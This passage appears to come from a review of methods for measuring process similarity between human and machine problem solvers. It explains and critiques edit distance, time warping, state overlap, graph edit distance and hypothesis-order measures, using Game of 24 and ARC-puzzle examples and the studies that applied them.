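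An average of 74 edits could therefore mean that people thought about the puzzles in very different ways, or that they thought about them similarly but clicked differently. Other evidence from the study makes the second explanation seem more likely. In a puzzle about lining up coloured boxes, people took many different routes but kept passing through the same few grids, typically ones with a whole object in place. People's written descriptions of the rules were also fairly consistent. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.41 for descriptions of the same puzzle, compared with 0.68 when the researchers shuffled descriptions between puzzles. The difference between these ratios overstates the agreement, though, because people describing the same puzzle will mention the same colours and shapes whatever they think the rule is.

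Ahn and colleagues avoided the problem of the two painters when they used edit distance on ARC-style puzzles. They measured how far each of a person's grids was from the answer that person eventually submitted, rather than comparing one person's sequence of grids with another's. This gives a curve of progress over time, which for both painters would fall from 10 to 0 one cell at a time. But the curve doesn't show which cells a person coloured, so two people doing quite different things at the same pace would have the same curve.

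### Steps that can go in either order

The painters look different because their steps can be done in any order. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the Game of 24, where the person multiplies 4 by 6 and then subtracts 1 from 2, while Machine 2 does the subtraction first. When the coder records states, this difference counts as only one edit, because both routes then reach the same state, B.

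Recording calculations instead changes the result. The person's record is now 4 + 6, 2 × 10, 4 × 6, 2 − 1, 1 × 24. Machine 1 did only the last three of these, so it is two deletions away. Machine 2 did all five but swapped two neighbouring steps, which also takes two edits to fix. Both machines score 2/5. Some versions of edit distance count such a swap as one edit, which would lower Machine 2's score to 1/5.

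The two machines tie, but Machine 1 left out part of what the person did, while Machine 2 differed only in order. A second score that ignores order can separate these mismatches. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare lists of actions for a household robot, which language models produced from everyday requests, with 40 lists written by people. Besides edit distance, the study counted the actions that appeared in one list but not the other, and separately recorded the difference in length. In the Game of 24 example, the count of unmatched actions is 2 for Machine 1 and 0 for Machine 2. In the robot study, the largest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was significantly closer to people than one of the smaller models on both measures, so its advantage wasn't only in how it ordered the actions.

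Researchers in educational testing have dealt with interchangeable steps by using several reference sequences. Hao, Shu and von Davier (2015), in *Analyzing Process Data from Game/Scenario-Based Tasks*, studied the logs of 1,325 students in a pilot of a US national assessment of technology and engineering skills. The students had to repair a village water pump with five possible faults. They could check for a fault (C), repair it (R) or test the pump (P). Only faults 4 and 5 were real, so C4 R4 P C5 R5 P was an ideal solution, as was C5 R5 P C4 R4 P.

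These two ideal solutions have six actions each and are four edits apart. A student who followed one of them perfectly would score poorly against the other, so Hao and colleagues used the smaller distance. This works as long as somebody has listed all the good orders. A student who checked for both faults at the start, then repaired and tested each in turn, would be two edits from the nearest ideal, even though this is a sensible way to fix a pump.

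The distances agreed quite well with students' marks under the test's own scoring rules. The correlation was −0.82 with the score for efficiency and −0.56 with the score for being systematic (negative because students further from the ideal tended to get lower marks). Using one symbol for all unnecessary checks and another for all unnecessary repairs made little difference.

As a check, Hao and colleagues also generated random strings of actions with the same range of lengths as the students' logs, and measured how far these were from the ideal solutions. The students' logs were clearly closer. If they hadn't been, the researchers could have learned little from the distance about what students did. When the reference was a short sequence for a fault that the pump didn't have, such as C1 R1 P, the students' logs were no closer to it than the random strings were.

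Most of the distances that failed this check still correlated strongly with the efficiency score. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that efficiency might not be a well-defined skill, but log length is a simpler explanation. Students lost efficiency marks for unnecessary actions, which also made their logs longer, and a log of twelve actions is at least nine edits from *any* sequence of three. Distance from an irrelevant sequence can therefore predict efficiency simply because it reflects how many actions a student took.

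These distances were also measured from an ideal sequence, not from other people's sequences, so a student could be far from the ideal and still be typical of students. To measure process similarity, an investigator has to replace the ideal sequence with records of what people actually did.

### Giving partial credit

Ordinary edit distance penalizes every edit equally, while weighted edit distance penalizes some less than others. *AgentLTL* (2026), which compares the software tools an AI agent uses with a reference list, adds 1 to the distance for using the wrong tool but only 0.5 for using the right tool with the wrong settings. In its worked example, the agent uses the first tool with the wrong setting, adds an unnecessary tool, and then uses the last tool correctly. The weighted distance is 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5, compared with an ordinary edit distance of 2.

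Weights are a good idea if the investigator knows in advance how similar two steps are. In the Game of 24, one might count states A and C as half a mismatch because both have three numbers left. Machine 2 would then be only 0.5 from the person. But state D also has three numbers left, so the same rule would count starting with the wrong sum the same as doing two correct sums in a different order. Hao and colleagues recommend setting all the weights to 1 unless there is a clear reason not to. They add that weights must be positive, and that undoing an edit must have the same weight as making it, or the result won't behave like a distance.

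### Counting what two records share

Another approach counts matches instead of edits. The *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come in between. The person's longest common subsequence with Machine 1 has four states (S A B G), and the one with Machine 2 has six (S D E S B G).

*Leveraging process data to assess adults' problem-solving skills* (He, Borgonovi and Paccagnella, 2021) applies this method to an international survey in which adults did tasks using simulated email, web pages and spreadsheets. It compares each person's actions with solutions that the test's designers considered optimal, and calculates two scores. The similarity score is the length of the common subsequence divided by the length of the optimal solution. The efficiency score is that same length divided by the length of the person's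 own record.

The similarity and efficiency scores can rank two people in opposite orders. In one of the paper's examples, the optimal solution has eight actions. One person takes 13 actions and includes seven of the eight, for a similarity of 0.88 and an efficiency of 0.54. Another takes only five actions, all in the optimal solution, but leaves out the other three, for a similarity of 0.63 and an efficiency of 1.00.

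In the Game of 24, which machine scores higher depends on the denominator. Dividing by the length of the person's record penalises a machine for leaving out things the person did, so Machine 1 scores 4/7 and Machine 2 scores 6/7. Dividing by the length of the machine's own record penalises it for doing things the person didn't, so Machine 1 scores 4/4 and Machine 2 still scores 6/7.

Each version can give misleading scores when a solver takes extra steps. Dividing by the length of the reference doesn't penalize extra steps, so a solver who takes enough of them can get a high score by accident. Dividing by the length of the solver's own sequence can sharply lower the score for harmless extra actions. One of the survey's tasks required typing, and He and colleagues counted each keystroke as an action. The average record had about 98 actions, although the task could be done in eight. Someone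 who typed a longer message would look less efficient even if they had solved the problem in the same way.

*Local alignment* finds the best-matching stretch within two records and leaves out the rest. The standard method, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing biological molecules, fills in a table like the one for edit distance. Matches add points, while mismatches and gaps subtract them. If a running total would fall below zero, it restarts at zero, so a good stretch can begin anywhere. The score is the highest number in the table.

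This makes sense if solvers might share a distinctive method for part of a problem but little else. If a match earns 1 point and a mismatch or gap loses 1, Machine 1 scores 4 and Machine 2 scores 5. If mismatches and gaps lose 3 points instead, both score 4. Machine 1 matches on the successful solution (S A B G) and Machine 2 on the failed attempt (S D E S), but you can't tell from the score alone which part matched.

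### Allowing for differences in pace

*Dynamic time warping* aligns two sequences in a way that lets one element match several, so that differences in pace cost little. It became popular in speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the cost of aligning the first *i* elements of one sequence with the first *j* of the other. Then

*W*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + min [ *W*(*i* − 1, *j*), *W*(*i*, *j* − 1), *W*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) ]

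where *c* is again 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The calculation starts from *W*(0, 0) = 0, and the other cells along the edges are infinite, so every element has to be paired with something. The formula resembles the one for edit distance, but there is no fixed charge for moving along one sequence while staying still in the other. The only cost is the mismatch between the elements being paired.

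Machine 1's single S can therefore be paired with the person's first four states, S D E S. The two S's add nothing to the distance, and D and E add 1 each. A, B and G all match, so the total is 2. The edit distance is 3 because it also includes the person's return to S. For Machine 2, the only mismatch is between A and C, so the distance is 1.

The next table compares the measures, calculated with and without the abandoned attempts. Higher numbers mean greater similarity, except for edit distance and time warping, where lower numbers do.

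| Measure | Machine 1, full record | Machine 2, full record | Machine 1, attempt dropped | Machine 2, attempt dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit distance ÷ longer length | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Common subsequence ÷ person's length | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Common subsequence ÷ machine's length | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Local alignment (penalty of 1) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
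| Dynamic time warping | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Machine 2 ranks higher on four of the five measures when the records are complete, but Machine 1 ranks higher on all five when they aren't. In this example, the choice of what to record affects the ranking more than the choice of formula.

Time warping is most useful for recordings sampled at regular intervals. If software notes the state of the puzzle once a second, a person who spends an extra minute looking at the starting numbers adds sixty more S's to the record. Edit distance would count nearly all of them as differences, while time warping would count none. Ignoring the pause is an advantage only if the pause is irrelevant. If the person spent that minute working out the solution, time warping discards some of the record's best evidence of thinking.

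Consecutive repeats are the only ones that time warping doesn't penalize. Comparing someone who goes back and forth between S and D several times with someone who does it once still adds a penalty, because each extra S has to be paired with a D, or the other way round. Time warping can also give a penalty of 0 to two sequences that aren't identical, such as S A B G and S S A B G, so strictly speaking it isn't a distance.

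Researchers often use it for physical movement, where pace varies a lot. For example, *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it separately to the states and the actions of simulated robot hands trained to move like human hands.

### Herding cows with a machine

*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used time warping to compare decisions. Each of 62 students played a video game in which they and an artificial partner had to herd three, four or five cows into a circle. All the artificial partners moved the same way once they had picked a cow, so any difference between them came from which cow they chose and when.

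The first type of partner followed rules derived from people's choices in earlier herding experiments. For example, if two cows were nearly in line with the circle, it went for the farther one first and collected the other on the way back. The second type had learned by trial and error while playing alongside the rule-based agent, which stood in for a human. The third had learned by playing with copies of itself.

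Fifty times a second, the game recorded which cow, if any, a player was herding. The researchers used time warping to compare each record with those of 21 people who had played the same trial from the same position with a human partner. They divided each resulting distance by the product of the two records' lengths, subtracted that from 1, and averaged the scores over the 21 people.

The rule-based agent was the most like people. With five cows, it scored 0.029 higher than the agent trained alongside it and 0.060 higher than the agent trained with copies of itself. With three cows, it scored 0.014 and 0.022 higher, respectively. With four, the only significant difference was that it scored 0.023 higher than the agent trained with copies of itself.

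Rules copied from people can be expected to produce human-like choices. The rules for two herders also came from the same earlier study that supplied the 21 human records, so the test wasn't fully independent. The comparison between the other two agents is more informative, because neither was given the rules directly. Training with the rule-based agent made a significant difference only with five cows, where the gain was 0.031.

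The size of these differences is hard to judge because of how the researchers adjusted for length. Their formula divides the cost of an alignment, which grows roughly in proportion to the length of the records, by the product of the two lengths, which grows with the square. Two seven-state sequences with nothing in common have a time-warping cost of 7, so the formula gives them a similarity of 1 − 7/49 = 0.86, although the researchers describe 0 as no overlap and 1 as perfect overlap. Longer records push the score even closer to 1. Ten seconds of play at fifty samples a second gives 500 entries, and two records of that length would score at least 0.99 even if they disagreed about all five cows at every moment. The reported gap of 0.060 is larger than that entire range, so either the records used were much shorter or the calculation differed slightly from the published formula.

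Students' similarity to other people depended on which agent they played with. With five cows, students playing with the rule-based agent scored 0.052 higher than students playing with the agent trained alongside it. This gap is almost as large as the largest difference between any two agents.

Averaging over 21 people also affects what a high score means. Suppose half of them collect the cows clockwise and half anticlockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise behaves like half the group, but its average score will be mediocre, and so will every human player's. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem with the water pump by using the nearest ideal solution. Comparing an agent with the nearest person would show whether it plays like at least one person, whereas the average shows how close it is to people in general. An agent that compromised between the two directions might get a high average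 score without playing like anyone.

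## Comparing intermediate states and search graphs

Sequence measures also give lower scores to solvers who visit the same states in a different order. When order doesn't matter to the investigator, they can compare the sets of states visited. *Intermediate-state agreement* is the extent to which two solvers pass through the same states between start and answer. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of states both solvers visited divided by the number visited by at least one of them. In the Game of 24 example, this was 4/6 (0.67) for Machine 1 and 5/7 (0.71) for Machine 2.

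Some of this agreement is automatic, because every solver starts at S and those who succeed end at G. The same four numbers have another solution, (6 + 2) × (4 − 1). A solver who went straight to it would share no intermediate states with the person but would still score 2/8. Leaving out S and G reduces that solver's score to 0, Machine 1's to 2/4 and Machine 2's to 3/5.

The score also ignores when a solver visited a state. A solver might multiply 4 by 6, fail to see how to use the 1 and the 2, go back to try 4 + 6 and 2 × 10, and finally return to 4 × 6. Her trajectory, S A S D E S A B G, would get a perfect score of 1.00 against the person's, although she had the right idea before making the mistake and the person had it afterwards.

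Even so, comparing sets of states doesn't fully remove the effect of order. When steps can be done in any order, the order a solver chooses determines which intermediate states it reaches. The two people who coloured a row of ten cells from opposite ends therefore have an overlap of only 2/20, or 0.10.

### Rare states

A shared state is stronger evidence of a similar route if few other people visit it. Teachers use similar reasoning about copying. They are more suspicious when two pupils make the same strange mistake than when both give the same right answer.

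One way to account for this is to weight each state by log₂(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of people who tried the puzzle and *n* is the number who visited that state. Search engines have long used similar weights so that a match on a common word counts for little. Suppose 64 people tried the Game of 24 example and visited the states as follows.

| | S | A | B | C | D | E | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
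| People who visited | 64 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 64 |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The score is now the total weight of shared states divided by the total weight of all states that either solver visited. Machine 1 scores 2/10 (0.20) and Machine 2 scores 9/12 (0.75). The machines had almost the same score before weighting, but Machine 2 now scores much higher because it made a mistake that hardly anyone makes.

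These weights are only as reliable as the counts used to compute them. If one person had visited E instead of two, its weight would have been 6. The problem is worse in small samples such as H-ARC, where about a dozen people tried each puzzle. A state that only the machine visited has a human count of zero, so the formula gives it an infinite weight unless the investigator makes an adjustment, such as adding 1 to every count. A state may also be rare because someone clicked the wrong cell, in which case sharing it is not evidence of how either solver thinks.

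### Bottleneck states

Bottleneck states, unlike rare states, are ones that most solvers pass through whatever route they take. Johnson and colleagues noticed examples in the puzzle about lining up coloured boxes, where people reached grids with whole objects in place. Most people began by either resizing the blank grid or copying the puzzle's input into it. Some then built the picture one object at a time, while others moved the red and yellow boxes into place. Johnson and colleagues thought this object-based planning was an important difference between people and the machine solvers of the time, but they were judging by eye and said the idea needed more research.

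Some bottlenecks come mostly from the editor rather than from how people think. People had to start from a blank 3 × 3 grid, so almost any solver whose puzzle had a larger answer would have to resize the grid or copy something over it. If a machine does this too, the editor explains the agreement. Agreement on a half-finished picture is more informative, provided that the solver could easily have reached the answer without passing through it.

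The number of visits required to call a state a bottleneck also matters. Kim and colleagues treat "popular states" as bottlenecks, but under their square-root rule, a grid needs only five visits to qualify on a puzzle with 25 attempts, so four-fifths of the attempts may never have reached it.

Weighting by rarity gives bottlenecks little or no weight, which suits an investigator who wants to know whether a machine resembles one particular person more than it resembles other people. To find out whether the machine works as people generally do, the investigator should count bottlenecks instead. In the invented sample of 64, the states that at least half of the people visited are S, A, B and G. Machine 1 visits all four and Machine 2 misses A, so Machine 1 is more typical of people, even though Machine 2 is more like this person.

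### Graphs of a search

Comparing only states leaves out the moves between them. Wurgaft and colleagues used search graphs that include both, with states as nodes and calculations as links. To check whether coders agreed, they used graph edit distance, which counts the node and link changes needed to turn one graph into another. The same measure can be used to compare solvers.

The person's graph has six nodes and five links. The return from E to S isn't a calculation, so it has no link. To turn this graph into Machine 1's, we delete D, E and the links S→D and D→E, which makes four changes. Wurgaft and colleagues allow two nodes to match only if they are the same state, so we can't relabel A as C to turn the person's graph into Machine 2's. We have to delete A and its two links, then add C and its two links, which makes six changes.

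To adjust for size, Wurgaft and colleagues divide the distance by the larger number of nodes plus the larger number of links, here 6 + 5 = 11. Machine 1's distance from the person is therefore 4/11 (0.36), and Machine 2's is 6/11 (0.55). Edit distance over the full sequences gives the opposite ranking.

The links reverse the ranking, because both machines need two node changes, but Machine 1 needs two link changes and Machine 2 needs four. Doing two calculations in the opposite order therefore adds more to the edit distance than leaving out the person's whole false start. An investigator can see this by reporting nodes and links separately. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), which deals with annotators' graphs of narratives, uses the Jaccard distance between sets of nodes or links as a milder measure alongside graph edit distance. In the Game of 24, the overlap of links is 3/5 for Machine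 1 and 3/7 for Machine 2.

The rule for matching nodes matters just as much. Many versions of graph edit distance count replacing one node with another as one edit. If we allow this and ignore which calculation each link represents, we can replace A with C and keep the links, so Machine 2's distance from the person is only 1/11. If we also ignore the node labels, its distance is 0, because both graphs have a two-step dead end and a three-step solution leading from the same start. Machine 1's distance is 4/11 under all three rules.

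Ignoring the labels lets an investigator compare searches on different puzzles, for example to see whether a machine goes as far as people do before giving up on an idea. But a machine whose false start was 6 − 1 and then 5 × 2 would also match the person perfectly. The stricter rule is better for checking whether two solvers tried the same things, as long as the investigator remembers how heavily it penalizes a change of order.

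The next table lists these measures alongside the earlier edit distance. Higher numbers mean greater similarity in the first three rows, and lower numbers do in the last three.

| Measure | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of states | 0.67 | 0.71 | Did they consider the same positions? |
| Overlap of states, weighted by rarity | 0.20 | 0.75 | Did they share unusual positions? |
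| Overlap of links | 0.60 | 0.43 | Did they make the same moves from the same positions? |
| Graph edit distance, same states only | 0.36 | 0.55 | Did they explore the same positions by the same moves? |
| Graph edit distance, relabelling allowed | 0.36 | 0.09 | Did their searches have a similar shape? |
| Edit distance over full sequences | 0.43 | 0.14 | Did they visit the same positions in the same order? |

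None of the graph measures shows which branch a solver tried first. If two people make the same two failed attempts in opposite orders before finding the same solution, their graphs are identical. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the order of operations separately, so the information is available.

### Adjusting for the size of the graph

Researchers also disagree about how to adjust for size. With their strict matching rule, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can give distances above 1, even though it looks as if it should stay between 0 and 1. If two graphs of equal size have nothing in common, turning one into the other means deleting all of the first and adding all of the second, which gives a distance of 2. Graphs of the same puzzle share at least the starting state, so their distance is always below 2, but it can easily exceed 1. This complicates the comparison between coders, because Wurgaft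 and colleagues assigned a distance of 1 whenever a language model's code failed to run, which isn't the worst possible score under the strict rule.

*From Variance to Invariance* divides by the combined size of both graphs, which does keep the result between 0 and 1. Machine 1's distance becomes 4/18 (0.22) and Machine 2's becomes 6/22 (0.27), so the order is the same but the gap is much smaller. *SSIG* (2023), a study of similarity between floor plans, divides by the product of the two node counts. This gives 4/24 and 6/36, which are equal. Dividing by a product also makes large graphs look more alike than small ones, the same problem as in the cow-herding study.

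*SSIG* also raises the more basic difficulty that nobody knows whether removing a node should count more or less than removing a link. If link changes count half as much as node changes, Machine 1's raw distance is 3 and Machine 2's is 4. If link changes count for nothing, both distances are 2.

Under the strict rule, if each state appears only once in a graph, the distance can be calculated by counting what one graph has and the other lacks. The looser versions are much harder to compute because the computer has to find the best pairing of nodes. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the graphs grow. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) therefore used a series of approximations and stopped after 15 minutes, or after 20 seconds in the experiment with the most comparisons. Stopping early can make two graphs look further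 apart than they are.

### When the problem dictates the steps

Two solvers may also agree because the problem gives them little choice. Some evidence of this comes from *STREET* (2023), which tested language models on questions that take several steps to answer. Each node in its graphs is a statement, and the links connect premises to the conclusions they support. A model's graph scored 1 minus its size-adjusted graph edit distance from a reference graph, or 0 if the model's answer was wrong. Scoring wrong answers as 0 may be reasonable in a test of reasoning ability, but it would hide cases where a machine made the same mistake as a person by following the same steps.

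One set of questions described a toy world and instructions for changing it. T5, an early language model trained on examples of the graphs, answered 69.6% of these questions correctly, and its graphs averaged 67.0% similarity. Since wrong answers scored 0 for similarity, the graphs for correct answers must have averaged about 96%. On school science questions, T5 answered 93.5% correctly, but its graphs averaged only 44.1% similarity, or about 47% for correct answers.

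The instructions for the toy world determine nearly every intermediate state, and a program derived the reference graphs from them. A science question can have several good explanations, and T5 lost marks if it chose a different one from the annotator. Experts had the same problem when they wrote their own graphs for 100 questions. They scored somewhat lower on two sets of questions than on the others, and *STREET* attributes this mainly to the number of valid explanations. Interpreting a machine's score therefore requires considering how much freedom the problem allows. The tools available to a solver also affect this freedom.

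### Larger actions and higher agreement

*ARCTraj* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the full set of logs behind the earlier study of mismatched actions. The logs cover about 10,000 attempts at the 400 ARC training puzzles. People used an online editor, O2ARC, which lets them select an object and then move, rotate, flip, copy or recolour it. The software records each selection and each change to the grid, so the logs show some of what people were attending to before they acted. About 64% of operations followed a single selection, and 91% followed no more than four.

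The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the dataset. It reports more than 300 participants in one place and about 100 in another, and one table lists 10,672 attempts while another lists 10,193. The number of participants matters more because it determines how much practice each person had. An average of 13.9 people tried each puzzle, so each person did about 56 puzzles on average if there were 100 participants, or about 19 if there were 300. Most H-ARC participants got only five. People who have done dozens of puzzles with the same editor may have developed habits that beginners don't share.

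Kim and colleagues propose a measure of agreement that doesn't require people to produce the same grids. Two people have a *shared intention* if they select the same region and apply the same type of operation to it, for example if both recolour the red square in the lower left corner. The similarity between two attempts is the number of region–operation pairs they share divided by the number that appear in either, after an adjustment for scale and rotation. Kim and colleagues report that people agreed strongly on the main changes in some puzzles, but chose different parts of the grid or used different operations in others.

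This measure handles differences in order better than the overlap of states. The two people colouring a row from opposite ends select the same ten cells and apply the same operation, so their similarity is 1.00 instead of 0.10. In the Game of 24, we can treat the numbers a solver picks as the region, which gives 0.60 for Machine 1 and 1.00 for Machine 2, the same scores as comparing calculations. But the size of an action still matters. If a third person selects the whole row and colours it at once, she shares no region–operation pairs with either of the others, so her similarity to each of them is 0.

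Grids that appeared in more than one attempt made up 43.7% of all the different grids that people produced in ARCTraj, compared with 11.4% in H-ARC for the same 400 puzzles. Kim and colleagues write that this convergence "implies shared cognitive structures and stable reasoning pathways". A simpler explanation is that larger actions leave fewer grids for people to pass through. The figures in the table come from Kim and colleagues' paper, except for the actions per attempt, which follow from its totals.

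| | ARCTraj | H-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per puzzle | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Actions per attempt, excluding selections | about 8 | about 31 |
| Actions on whole objects, excluding selections | 37.7% | 0.9% |
| Different grids | 33,608 | 68,914 |
| Grids in more than one attempt | 14,688 | 7,834 |
| Share of grids in more than one attempt | 43.7% | 11.4% |

The size of the actions an editor allows can greatly change how many grids people have in common, even when they all have the same idea. Suppose a puzzle's answer is three blue bars, each four cells long, on a grid that is already the right size. Twenty people know the answer, and each colours it in a random order. If they colour one cell at a time, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible grids. On average they will produce about 193 different grids, of which about 22, or 11%, will appear in more than one attempt. (This is close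 to H-ARC's figure only by coincidence, since a puzzle with more cells would give a lower one.) If they colour a whole bar at a time, there are only eight possible grids, and almost certainly all eight will appear in more than one attempt.

So larger actions alone could produce an even bigger gap than the one between ARCTraj and H-ARC. Kim and colleagues partly accept this, since they also write that object-level actions "compress the state space". ARCTraj provides some evidence for it too, because everyone used the same editor. In their earlier study, Kim and colleagues found that people tended to scatter over many different grids when a puzzle required them to move or fill many individual cells. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the shortest solution listed takes five actions or fewer for seven of the ten puzzles with the least convergence. People still scattered on these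 puzzles, perhaps because they didn't notice the short solution or didn't know the tools well enough.

The datasets differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. ARCTraj participants started with the puzzle's input already in the editor, whereas H-ARC participants started with a blank 3 × 3 grid and had more to build. ARCTraj also has more attempts per puzzle, so each grid had more chances to come up twice. Kim and colleagues give two figures for the number of different grids in H-ARC. They use 68,914 to calculate the percentage, but they also give 127,146, which matches the figure LeGris and colleagues report. If the larger number is right and the number of shared grids is unchanged, H-ARC's share falls to 6.2%.

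People probably have a good deal in common in how they see these puzzles. Johnson and colleagues found that people converged on grids with whole objects even though the editor had no tool for moving or rotating an object, which is hard to explain by the size of the actions. But we can't tell from the difference between 43.7% and 11.4% how much of the convergence in ARCTraj comes from shared thinking. Similarly, a machine that used object-level tools could agree with people more than one that coloured single cells, without reasoning any more like a person.

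One way to separate the two explanations would be to simulate solvers that know the answer to each puzzle but build it in a random order with each editor's tools. If people in ARCTraj converged more than simulated solvers with the same tools, the size of the actions couldn't account for the excess. Another way would be to keep only the H-ARC grids in which a person had just finished an object, then recalculate the percentage. If it rose to around 40%, most of the gap would come from how finely the two editors divide up the same work.

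## Comparing the order of hypotheses and the kinds of reasoning step

Two people can have the same idea about a puzzle and still leave very different records, because they colour the cells in a different order or use different tools. Comparing their ideas instead of their grids can avoid this problem. In puzzles where the solver has to work out a rule, the ideas are hypotheses, and *hypothesis order* is the sequence in which the solver considers them. A coarser approach labels each reasoning step only by its kind, such as planning or checking.

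### Why the order matters

Several experiments suggest that people don't weigh up every possible rule and pick the best, so the rule they think of first may affect which one they choose. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), Neil Bramley and colleagues asked people to work out which parts of a small system affected which others by switching parts on or off. Participants marked the causal links they believed in as they went along. Their successive answers tended to resemble each other more than the evidence alone would justify. Bramley and colleagues explain this with a model in which a learner keeps one hypothesis at a time and makes small changes to it when new evidence doesn't fit.

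Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, propose that people generate a few hypotheses at random, each close to the one before, and judge how likely something is from those few. They asked people how likely it was that a scene contained an object from a broad group. People gave higher estimates when the question mentioned a few likely members of the group, and lower ones when it mentioned unlikely members, although the question was logically the same. So a person who has to think of hypotheses and a machine that receives a list of them aren't doing the same task.

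The order in which people see evidence also affects which rules they find. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Bonan Zhao, Christopher Lucas and Bramley (2024) had people learn how the stripes and spots on one object changed the length of another. The full rule was to multiply the length by the number of stripes and then subtract the number of spots. People who first saw the simpler examples, where only the stripes affected the length, found the full rule more often than people who saw the same examples in the opposite order. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people store a concept once they have found it and use it to build the next.

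These results affect how to set up a comparison. If a person sees the clues one at a time and a language model gets them all in one prompt, their hypotheses may come in a different order simply because they received the evidence differently.

### Finding out which hypotheses a solver considers

The most direct method is to ask for the solver's best guess after each clue. In an ARC puzzle, the investigator could reveal one pair of grids at a time and ask for the rule after each. This gives a list of guesses, each matched to a clue, in the same form for people and machines. But it misses any hypothesis the solver forms and drops between two questions, and a solver who has no hypothesis may invent one. Asking may also change later guesses. A person who has just written down a rule may be reluctant to drop it, and a language model's earlier answers stay in the text it is working from.

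The investigator can instead look for hypotheses in a think-aloud transcript, or in what a model writes before it answers. This can catch ideas that come and go between two questions, but a coder has to decide whether "maybe it's the colours" is a hypothesis or just a remark.

A third method infers hypotheses from the tests a solver chooses. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who proposes 8, 10, 12 may be testing "numbers that go up by two" or "even numbers in increasing order". Wason asked people to write down their reasons, which helped to tell such cases apart.

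*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with so few hypotheses that a test is much easier to interpret. There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, then has to identify the 90% button.

At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the unusual one. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability for A rises to

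0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%

and each of the others falls to about 21%. If A shows green, its probability drops to about 6% and the others rise to about 31%. The evidence therefore ranks the four hypotheses after every press, and the investigator can check whether the player's next press goes to the leader. In this game, pressing the leader is also the best strategy. At random moments, up to three buttons were unavailable, so a player whose favourite was missing had to reveal a second choice. This helps to distinguish someone who follows the evidence from someone who just keeps pressing the same button.

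Forty-six people completed 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 games under each condition. People found the unusual button about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best models, while a perfect player would find it 67.8% of the time. To see where the solvers went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right given only the results of the solver's presses. The gap between this figure and the perfect player's success rate is the loss from choosing poor tests, and the rest of the solver's shortfall comes from drawing poor conclusions.

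Letting models reason at length before choosing reduced the loss from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor tests by only 3.0. With this reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its tests less well. A score based only on final answers would have put the best models level with people. People's button presses also followed the ranking more closely than the models' did, especially when the top-ranked button was unavailable. This is evidence about hypothesis order because it shows what a solver turns to when the first choice is ruled out.

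Inferring a solver's hypotheses from its tests works only if the solver uses those hypotheses to choose its tests. In the game, GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose its presses almost independently of the evidence. The buttons it pressed had about a 25% chance of being the unusual one, the same as with random pressing, but its final choice in the 15-press games had a 52% chance on average. Someone who inferred GPT-5's beliefs from its presses would have wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing.

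### Scoring two lists of hypotheses

The simplest way to compare two lists of hypotheses is to check whether the first hypothesis is the same. The usual measure for comparing the whole order is *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation. It is the number of pairs of hypotheses that appear in the same order in both lists, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

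Suppose a person and a machine play the Game of 24 by working backwards. Before combining any numbers, each lists multiplications that give 24, in the order they come up. The person lists 4 × 6 (A), 3 × 8 (B), 2 × 12 (C) and 1 × 24 (D), and the machine lists A, C, B, D. Four hypotheses make six pairs, and the lists disagree only on the order of B and C, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This is weak evidence of similarity, because a machine that ordered the list at random would score at least as well one time in six (four of the 24 possible orders).

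Another approach is to compare transitions, meaning which hypothesis immediately follows which. The table compares three possible machine lists with the person's list, A B C D.

| Machine's list | Same first hypothesis | Kendall's tau | Transitions shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A C B D | yes | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |
| B A C D | no | 0.67 | 1 of 3 |
| B C D A | no | 0.00 | 2 of 3 |

Tau gives the first two lists the same score because it counts a swap at the beginning the same as a swap in the middle. If people revise their beliefs locally, as Bramley and colleagues think, a different starting point matters more, because later hypotheses grow out of earlier ones. The last list has the lowest tau because the machine comes to 4 × 6 late, but it shares the most transitions because the machine moves from 3 × 8 to 2 × 12 to 1 × 24, as the person does.

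One short list of hypotheses from each solver contains too few transitions for a fair comparison. With many people and repeated runs of the machine, the investigator can estimate transition probabilities. For example, if 60% of people who give up on 4 × 6 try 3 × 8 next, the investigator can check whether the machine does so about as often. But a transition table predicts the next hypothesis from the latest one alone, so it can't distinguish a solver who remembers what has already failed from one who is likely to return to it.

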